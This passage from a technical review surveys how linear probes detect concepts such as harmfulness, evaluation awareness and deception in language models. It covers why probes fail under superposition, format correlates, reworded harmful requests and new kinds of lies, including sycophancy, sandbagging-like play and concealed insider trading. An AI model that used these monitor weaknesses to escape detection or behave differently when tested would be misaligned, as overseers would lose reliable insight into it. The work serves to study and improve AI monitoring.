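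Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more conventional attack. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This is probably because each feature then overlaps only its partner, and the ReLU removes the resulting negative interference. A linear probe has no ReLU, so a text containing both features in such a pair could score close to zero for each.

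They also tested the reverse effect by training networks on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one. But adversarially trained networks were often even more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the amount of overlap can't be the only thing that affects robustness.

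### Which overlaps make a direction sensitive?

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which changes to the input do the most damage. Suppose a network computes h = Ex, and a class or probe with weights w gives the score w·h. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·Eδ. For a fixed size of δ, the change is largest when

δ ∝ Eᵀw

which means altering each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps w. To push an example from class j to class k, the attacker replaces w with w_k − w_j. An input that has nothing to do with either class is still useful to the attacker if its direction overlaps that difference.

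Stevinson and colleagues ran a standard search for damaging changes on small networks that compressed 6, 30 or 90 classes into a third as many dimensions. The changes it found had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another test, the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then didn't change that class's inputs. The formula implies that changing the other classes' inputs can't change that class's score either. A single concept can therefore be well protected even in a model with more features than dimensions.

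The same pattern appeared in 12-layer image classifiers, but its strength depended on how tightly the researchers compressed the last layer. They compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. For ten classes of image, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and only 0.16 when it had ten. The classifier with two dimensions was also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, strengthened the pattern without explicit compression. It reduced the number of dimensions the classifier effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

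### Why does robust training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis didn't explain why adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network drops features that an attack can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. Elimadi tested this with 100 features of known strength, 30 strong and 70 weak. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, an ordinary network kept all 100.

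The match is perfect partly because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the limit on the attack depended on the size of the whole input. Calculated from the published settings, that limit is about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have, so an attack could overwhelm any weak feature. The experiment shows that dropping features can reduce superposition, but real features probably don't divide so neatly into strong and weak.

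Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in image classifiers from the activity of sparse autoencoders. Adversarial training increased the estimate with two classes, in some cases doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Elimadi's explanation fits the losses but not the gains. However, the estimates are indirect because they depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features.

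### How much of this applies to language models?

Superposition almost certainly occurs in language models. Bereska and colleagues estimated that one layer of Pythia-70M, with about 500 dimensions, represents the equivalent of several thousand features. It is much less clear how often superposition makes a network vulnerable. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments link overlapping directions to successful attacks, but nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks. Elhage and colleagues were also hesitant to extend their result to attacks in practice.

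The gap is even wider for safety probes. Stevinson and colleagues could read the class directions from the weights of the last layer, whereas safety probes usually read middle layers, where the interfering features are unknown. Their attacks also changed pixels by tiny amounts, while a language model user can only swap whole tokens. The one-token edits described earlier are a rough test of interference in language models. They disturbed the autoencoder features far more than the harmfulness probes. This is what one would expect if the disturbances mostly cancelled along the harmfulness direction, like the shifts with random signs, but an attacker targeting the probe would try to find edits whose disturbances add up along that direction.

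A linear probe may also do worse than the model itself at reading an overlapping feature. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), two classes that a flat boundary separates in feature space may no longer be linearly separable after the model compresses that space into its activations.

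### Where do related features go?

Most of the toy networks used features that occurred independently, but safety features often occur together. For example, a request about weapons is more likely than average to mention violence. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features often occurred together, their directions were at right angles if the network had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the directions were side by side, and with fewer still, they merged into one that represented the sum of the two features. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. By this account, two related kinds of harm may have clearly separate directions in a large model and nearly the same direction in a small one.

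*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied correlations from real text by training networks to compress and restore lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Here, overlap often helped. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" were close together, so the presence of one word helped the network recover the other. "Beatles" was nearly unrecoverable when it was the only word in the list, but in 81% of the real passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved its recovery.

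The researchers tested which words a linear readout could recover from a network with 800 dimensions. They counted a word as recovered if it scored at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning that their directions overlapped others but a linear readout still recovered them. Another 4,073 words were in non-linear superposition, meaning that only a non-linear readout recovered them.

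If a model stores a rare safety concept the way this network stored its less frequent words, no linear probe will read it well, however many labelled examples the researcher collects. But words in a small network are only a loose analogy for concepts such as deception, which a language model computes over many layers.

The help a concept gets from surrounding features depends on correlations in the training text. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference lines up less well with the signal when new texts have different correlations. A concept whose score relies on its usual context may therefore be hard to detect when someone writes about it in an unusual way.

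### Rebuilding a missing probe from the others

Overlap between concepts can also provide a backup. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes for 13 concepts on Qwen2.5-7B. They removed one probe at a time and asked how much of it the other 12 could replace. Their measure of overlap is the in-span fraction:

ISF = ‖Qw‖² / ‖w‖²

Here w is the removed probe's weight vector, and Qw is the part of it that a weighted combination of the other probes can reproduce. The result is 0 if w is at right angles to all the others and 1 if they can reproduce it exactly.

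They then tried to detect the missing concept in other models using only the directions that the remaining 12 probes could read. To match the models' activations, they ran the same unlabelled texts through both. These are eight of the 13 results:

| Removed concept | In-span fraction | AUC in Qwen2.5-3B | AUC in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.003 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Content flagged by moderation | 0.021 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
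| Jailbreaking | 0.161 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Toxicity | 0.173 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Privacy | 0.206 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Violence | 0.226 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sexual content | 0.254 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Discrimination | 0.288 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Lee and Kondor conclude that a concept can be rebuilt from other concepts' probes if it shares structure with them, but not if it is isolated. Violence and discrimination share such structure, while sentiment is isolated. Sentiment's in-span fraction is about 0.003, the same as expected for a random direction, since the twelve probes span only 12 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. When a similar set included sentiment's own probe, sentiment reached an AUC of 0.97 in both models.

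The rest of the table fits less well. The paper describes moderation as near chance, but its AUC was about 0.75. Privacy and sexual content had above-average overlap but still fell to chance. Across all 13 concepts, the correlation between in-span fraction and AUC works out at only 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the model. In a second analysis of 18 concepts, Lee and Kondor found a correlation of 0.74 to 0.80, but 11 of those concepts still had their own probes in the set, which made their in-span fraction about 1. Much of that correlation may reflect the advantage of having a probe for the concept.

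The measure may predict so poorly partly because it treats all dimensions alike, as the ordinary cosine does, so it can be low for probes that give nearly the same scores. The jailbreaking probe seems to be an example. Its weights overlap only modestly with those of the other probes, but its AUC stayed at 0.93, which Lee and Kondor attribute to correlations with the toxicity and harmful-content probes.

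A concept may be easy to detect with its own probe even when the other probes can't replace that probe. In a separate test, the AUC for a privacy concept with no probe in the set was about 0.68 when the researchers matched only the directions that the other probes measure, and between 0.93 and 0.95 when they matched the full activations.

### How the same overlap can help and harm

Let C be the concept of interest and B another feature, with a cosine of 0.5 between their directions. Each adds 1 along its own direction when present, and other noise gives the scores a spread of 0.5. A probe along C's direction then gives an average score of 0 to texts with neither feature, 0.5 to texts with B alone, 1 to texts with C alone and 1.5 to texts with both. How well it works depends on where B appears:

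| Where B appears | AUC, probe along C | AUC, probe at right angles to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Only in texts with C | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Only in texts without C | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The overlap between concept C and feature B helps when B accompanies C and does harm when B appears alone. It also provides a backup, because a probe along B's direction can still detect C with an AUC of 0.76 when the probe for C is missing and B doesn't vary. Putting the probe for C at right angles to B stops B from affecting it, but loses the extra help from B and some of C's own signal.

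How much overlap is acceptable therefore depends on what the probe is for. A filter meant to catch any harmful request works almost as well if its violence score also rises for requests involving discrimination. A probe that must tell dangerous requests from harmless questions on the same subject needs the part of the concept's direction that doesn't overlap with the subject's direction.

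## When does a probe read something that merely accompanies the concept?

A probe can fail even if no other feature interferes with the concept inside the model. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a question and every harmless one is a command. A probe that detects questions will score perfectly on this data but miss harmful commands. The model's representation of harmfulness will then look brittle, although the probe never read it and the model still represents questions as clearly as before.

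### How balancing the examples changes the direction

In a made-up model, prompts from tests have a mean of +1 on the first axis, and prompts from ordinary use have a mean of −1. Benchmark format moves activations to +2 on the second axis, and casual format to −2. The spread is 1 on both axes, so the four kinds of prompt have these means:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
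| Ordinary use | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

A researcher who collects only benchmark-format tests and casual ordinary prompts gets a difference of means of (2, 4), which is 63° from the concept's direction. On prompts like these, the probe has a d′ of 4.5 and an AUC above 0.999. If the model didn't represent the concept at all, the AUC would still be 0.998.

On the other two kinds of prompt, the probe nearly always scores ordinary prompts higher than tests. Along the direction (1, 2), casual tests average 1 − 4 = −3 and ordinary prompts in benchmark format average −1 + 4 = 3. The AUC is 0.03, although the probe detects format as well as before.

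With equal numbers of all four kinds, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The format cancels and the difference of means points along the concept. A partly balanced dataset helps the Fisher direction much more than the difference of means, because the Fisher direction takes account of how much format varies within each class:

| Share of each class in its usual format | Angle from concept, difference of means | Angle from concept, Fisher | AUC on swapped formats, difference of means | AUC on swapped formats, Fisher |
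|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63° | 63° | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 58° | 33° | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 45° | 14° | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0° | 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The balanced probe has an AUC of 0.92 regardless of which format is paired with which class. That is lower than the unbalanced probe's score on data like its training data, so balancing the dataset can make a probe look worse.

A probe can use the format even when the concept alone separates the classes perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Such a classifier uses a correlated feature whenever that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary. If the made-up model had no noise, a boundary based on the concept alone would have a margin of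 1, while one that also used format would have a margin of 2.24.

Amnesic probing has this problem too. If the probe's direction mixes the concept with a correlate, deleting that direction can change the behaviour of a model that never used the concept.

### Recognising a test, or the layout of a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for this ability, called evaluation awareness, by training probes to separate benchmark questions from user chats. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore collected all four combinations of purpose and format:

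- **Benchmark-format tests:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks
- **Casual tests:** opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations
- **Casual ordinary prompts:** users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- **Benchmark-format ordinary prompts:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems

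Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe's training data had only benchmark-format tests and casual ordinary prompts. The paired probe's training data had all four kinds, with a fifth of the examples held out for testing. At layer 24, the probes labelled these shares of the prompts as tests:

| Probe | Benchmark-format tests | Casual tests | Casual ordinary prompts | Benchmark-format ordinary prompts |
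|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe made almost the same errors at every reported layer from 8 to 31. Its labels followed the format regardless of the purpose.

Several controls narrow down what the probe detected. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sampled ShareGPT to match the benchmark lengths. To test the effect of genre, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ordinary messages in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark layout. The standard probe labelled about 0% of these as tests, so a formal tone alone didn't produce that label. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing them raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had masked part of the effect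 of format.

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. It separates real benchmark questions from rewritten user messages, but it may not be detecting their purpose. All the ordinary prompts and none of the tests began as ShareGPT messages, so the probe could have learned to recognise the topics ShareGPT users write about. The held-out examples can't rule this out because they came from the same sources. Devbunova acknowledges that the casual tests are also a weak stand-in, since the first line of a MuTual dialogue has little to mark it as part of a test. The paired probe also labelled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are safety benchmarks. To show that it recognises tests in general, it would have to work on new sources for all four kinds of prompt.

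### Harmful requests and their harmless copies

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in probes for malicious requests. They trained linear classifiers on the last layer's activations at the last token in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, with a range of 84% to 100%.

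The probes did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Each had learned from harmless instructions in a dataset called Alpaca and harmful requests from one other dataset. These are the ranges across the seven models:

| Source of harmful training requests | Harmless Dolly prompts accepted | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
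| ForbiddenQuestions | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. A uniform threshold shift can't explain that. The probes may have learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while many harmful requests in the other datasets are commands, like the harmless ones in Alpaca.

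To test the role of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also caused the probes to misclassify 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

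These results don't show that the probes ignored harmful content altogether, because the study reports decisions at a fixed cut-off, and a harmful request could score higher than its harmless copy when both are above it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, the harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the main set of matched pairs, even though the original cut-offs flagged most of the harmless partners.

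A probe's performance drops less on new datasets when its training data is more varied. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

Many of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Giving more weight to some examples, or balancing the classes, didn't close the gap. Reweighting can't supply a missing combination, such as harmless prompts in the style of a dataset that contains only attacks. But missing combinations don't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both classes.

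### Text-only baselines and matched pairs

The easiest check for a correlate is to train a classifier on the words alone. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this for 14 public safety datasets and got AUCs of 0.70 to 1.00. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected sycophantic replies almost as well as activation probes did, trailing by 0.01 to 0.03 AUC on a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model.

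A probe and a word-count classifier can score about the same while using different cues. In *The Entanglement Wall*, classifiers based on word and character counts had an AUC of about 0.98 on the broad contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, nearly as high as the probes. On the matched pairs, the classifiers fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, while the probes fell much less. The probes must therefore have been using something the classifiers had not learned.

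Matched pairs remove correlates from the data itself. Wu and Wei made more than 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share as much wording as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that produces passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is for a printer that produces passable "stage money". Claude wrote the pairs while a program tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Correlates still reappear easily. Even after further corrections, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than only on the harmless side, though this is a small share of the dataset.

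A probe that does very well after training on only a handful of examples may have learned an easy correlate of the concept. Wu and Wei's probes reached a median AUC of 0.90 on public datasets with only 32 labelled examples, but were still near chance with 32 examples on matched true and false statements.

Even matched prompts can differ in a cue that accompanies the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair matched for style, length and topic. In some pairs, the test version explicitly mentions a benchmark or a test, so the direction might respond mainly to such mentions.

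### Control labels and counterexamples

Control labels measure how accurate a probe can be when there is no concept to read. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real labels was much weaker evidence that the model represented grammar.

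Random labels like these test whether a probe can memorise, not whether it relies on a correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that tests for a correlate. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Transplants help more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so the researchers measured how much the probes gained from position alone by shuffling labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

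The same method would work for format. A researcher would shuffle the labels among prompts with the same format, train a control probe and compare it with the original. If prompts with the same format always have the same label, shuffling changes nothing and the two probes are identical, so the researcher can't tell from the data whether the original probe reads the concept or the format.

Another check is to test the probe on examples where either the concept or a suspected correlate is present without the other. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that lie detectors were reading whether a model had followed instructions. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Across such questions, eight of the nine existing probes they compared had AUCs of only 0.03 to 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B.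 They then trained a new probe partly on questions whose instructions demanded a false answer, and it reached an AUC of 1.000.

Passing such a test rules out only the correlate it targets. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on this test and on two others that target different correlates, but had an AUC of 0.17 on role-played answers. Counterexamples can also keep the correlate and remove the concept. In *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, deception probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, reciting a deceptive line as an actor or translating one.

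### When is the probe at fault, and when the representation?

If a probe fails on new data but a better-trained probe can read the concept from the same model, the failure counts against the first probe. In *The Entanglement Wall*, probes trained on matched pairs reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections of pairs. Text-only classifiers trained on the pairs had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96 in the main collection, so wording could explain much of the probes' success, but probably not all of it.

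Wang and colleagues also blame the probes, because the models classified at least 96.5% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly when asked directly. But a model may work out whether a request is harmful only after being asked, so the activations the probe originally read might not contain the answer. The researchers also didn't ask the models about the harmless copies that the probes had misclassified.

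In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the request and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets absent from the probe's training data, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in Llama and 3.2 in Gemma, but by only 0.6 in Qwen, where the average was already high. Asking for a meaningless choice between "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Some of the failure on new datasets may therefore depend on what the model is preparing to do when the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin don't claim that their improved probe reads harmfulness itself.

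The failure is evidence against the representation when new probes also fail despite plenty of balanced examples. Wu and Wei come close to showing this for truth. With a million labels, a probe that read every layer reached an AUC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 on the largest. The smaller model's performance had levelled off, so its remaining errors probably come from missing knowledge, or knowledge that a linear probe can't read, rather than too few labels.

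The evidence on evaluation awareness is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. The best AUC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491 and tended to treat anything in benchmark format as a test, as the standard probe had. Either the model represents a prompt's purpose without using that representation to classify it, or the paired probe succeeded by detecting where the prompts came from.

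## Why do truth and deception probes work on some kinds of falsehood and fail on others?

A truth probe that fails on a new kind of falsehood may have learned a correlate of truth, such as format or phrasing. It may also have learned a direction that does track truth, but only for some kinds of falsehood, because a model could represent a wrong sum, a flattering answer and a cover story along different directions. If models have one general truth direction, a probe trained on simple facts could in principle catch lies its developer never thought of, but if they have many separate ones, it can catch only lies that resemble its training data. Researchers have found evidence for both views.

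### The case for separate directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven sets of questions that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In the main experiment, on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probes trained on three sets that test factual recall worked on one another's questions. The probes trained on biology and mathematics mostly didn't work outside their own subject.

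Training on a mixture of sets didn't fix this. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of the six individual probes also did worse, even with the weights chosen to work best on labelled examples from the seventh set.

Azizian and colleagues' geometric evidence is weaker. Most pairs of their probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.3 or 0.4 is a substantial overlap. They also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. But when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse method tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different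 coordinates to read the same signal.

### The case for a general direction

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as chemical symbols and the locations of cities, and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics with the two Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or".

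Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures had more to do with the models than with the probes. But they set a low standard for success, counting any AUC above 0.5. The choice of layer could also explain some failures, because Poulis and colleagues found that probes in early layers rank negated statements backwards. In Llama-2-7B, however, no layer separated true from false statements well on most topics.

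A comparison with word-only classifiers also suggests that small and large models differ. A pair of numbers that makes "x is larger than y" true makes "x is smaller than y" false. A classifier that sees only the words and is trained on "larger than" statements therefore gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). Marks and Tegmark's probe did almost as badly on LLaMA-2-13B, at 7% accuracy. On the 70B model it reached 55%, which is close to guessing.

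The two sides also measured different things. Bao and colleagues mainly probed early-middle layers on short statements that people had written or selected, while Azizian and colleagues probed late layers on the models' own answers. A probe for correct answers may partly detect the model's certainty, which could be represented differently in arithmetic and in biology.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

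Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply. The data covered five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying:

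| Kind | Example or definition |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |
| Sycophantic lying | The model drops its own answer and gives the user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true one counts as the lie |

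To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a short biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases.

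Probes trained and tested on the same kind all had AUCs above 0.95, so a probe's failure to transfer to another kind doesn't mean that kind is hard to detect. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes had AUCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

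The expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank its examples backwards and have an AUC near 0, while one that tracked whether a statement met expectations would have an AUC near 1. The result of 0.55 suggests that the probes responded to a mixture of the two, or that neither signal lay along their directions in this setting. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, because it had learned to treat true statements as lies and that rule partly carried over.

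A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together worked well on every kind, about as well as the best individual probe for each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one kind usually doesn't find it.

### Perpendicular probes that agree

Part of the disagreement also comes from how similarity between probes is measured. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to dimensions where the activations vary more, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56%, and it was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things. But the transfer failures they measured don't depend on the cosine and still need explaining.

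The close relationship behind the figure of 0.98 isn't specific to truth. The measure also worked in simulations with artificial data, where R² was between 0.957 and 0.999, compared with 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine. Because the measure depends on labelled test data and their covariance, it is better for explaining a failure to transfer than for predicting one.

### Does a joint probe show that there is one direction?

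Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all of their tasks. It did only slightly worse than the single-task probes, and about as well as a probe made by summing their weights. They take this as evidence for separate directions, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with each other when added. But probes that overlap with the same sign would reinforce each other, and Ying and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar result.

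A made-up example shows why a successful joint probe fits both views. Suppose wrong facts move activations by 3 units along one axis and flattery moves them by 3 units along a second, perpendicular axis, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A probe for wrong facts has an AUC of 0.98 on wrong facts and 0.50 on flattery. A probe that adds the two axes together has a d′ of 3/√2, or 2.12, on each kind of falsehood, which gives an AUC of 0.93. If each kind of text has a standard deviation of only 0.2 along the other kind's axis, the joint probe's AUC rises to 0.98, almost the same as that of a probe for one kind. So a single direction can detect both kinds even if the model has no shared representation of falsehood.

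Ying and colleagues looked for shared and separate directions more directly. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had five general directions. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. These single-domain probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

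In a second experiment, they erased all the information a linear probe could use to detect one kind of falsehood, then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes were still perfect on their own kind but now failed on some of the others. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share some directions but not all. Some of the narrow directions may not represent truth at all, though. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and if it phrased false statements differently from true ones in one domain, that would also produce a direction that works only there.

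The steering results fit the idea that a joint probe is a sum of separate parts. The researchers shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much higher the log-probability of the right answer was than that of a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 5% to 7%. The comparison also favours the domain-specific directions, because many came from factual data like the test questions. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it to produce answers.

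### Sycophancy after chat training

Chat training partly explains why probes do worse on sycophantic lies than on other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on the five kinds of truth other than ethical truth. On sycophantic lies, the probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. In d′ terms, separation fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.3, so chat training removed at least half of an already small separation.

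In Qwen models, the shift appeared only when Ying and colleagues increased the penalty on large probe weights, so it is less certain that chat training generally changes how models represent sycophancy. They suggest that the shift may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but they didn't test whether reversing it would make a model less sycophantic.

### Lies that the training data left out

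A developer needs a joint probe to detect new kinds of lie more than the kinds it was trained on. The evidence on whether joint probes generalize to new kinds is mixed. Azizian and colleagues found that performance fell sharply on every task they left out of training, but Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks.

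More flexible detectors have the same problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. The lies were ones that models told in 12 situations, including denying an ability, flattering a user and hiding the real reason for an answer. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but the AUC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, even when the training data covered half of the types. Since these detectors weren't linear probes, being restricted to a single direction can't fully explain why detectors fail on new types of lie.

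How well detectors transferred depended more on how similar two situations looked than on whether both involved deceit. Detectors trained on models that denied being able to read text art also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, since both groups pretended to lack a skill. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some examples may not be lies in the same sense. A model may be unable to tell why it chose an answer, in which case its false explanation conceals nothing. A flattering reply may be a reflex, and playing a company spokesperson may change what the model treats as true. About a quarter of the labels also changed after another model reviewed them.

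Probe performance also depends heavily on how researchers elicit the training examples. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that, across 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt (the instructions that tell the model how to behave) explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The choice of layer and the way of combining tokens explained far less.

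### Restricting what the probe can use

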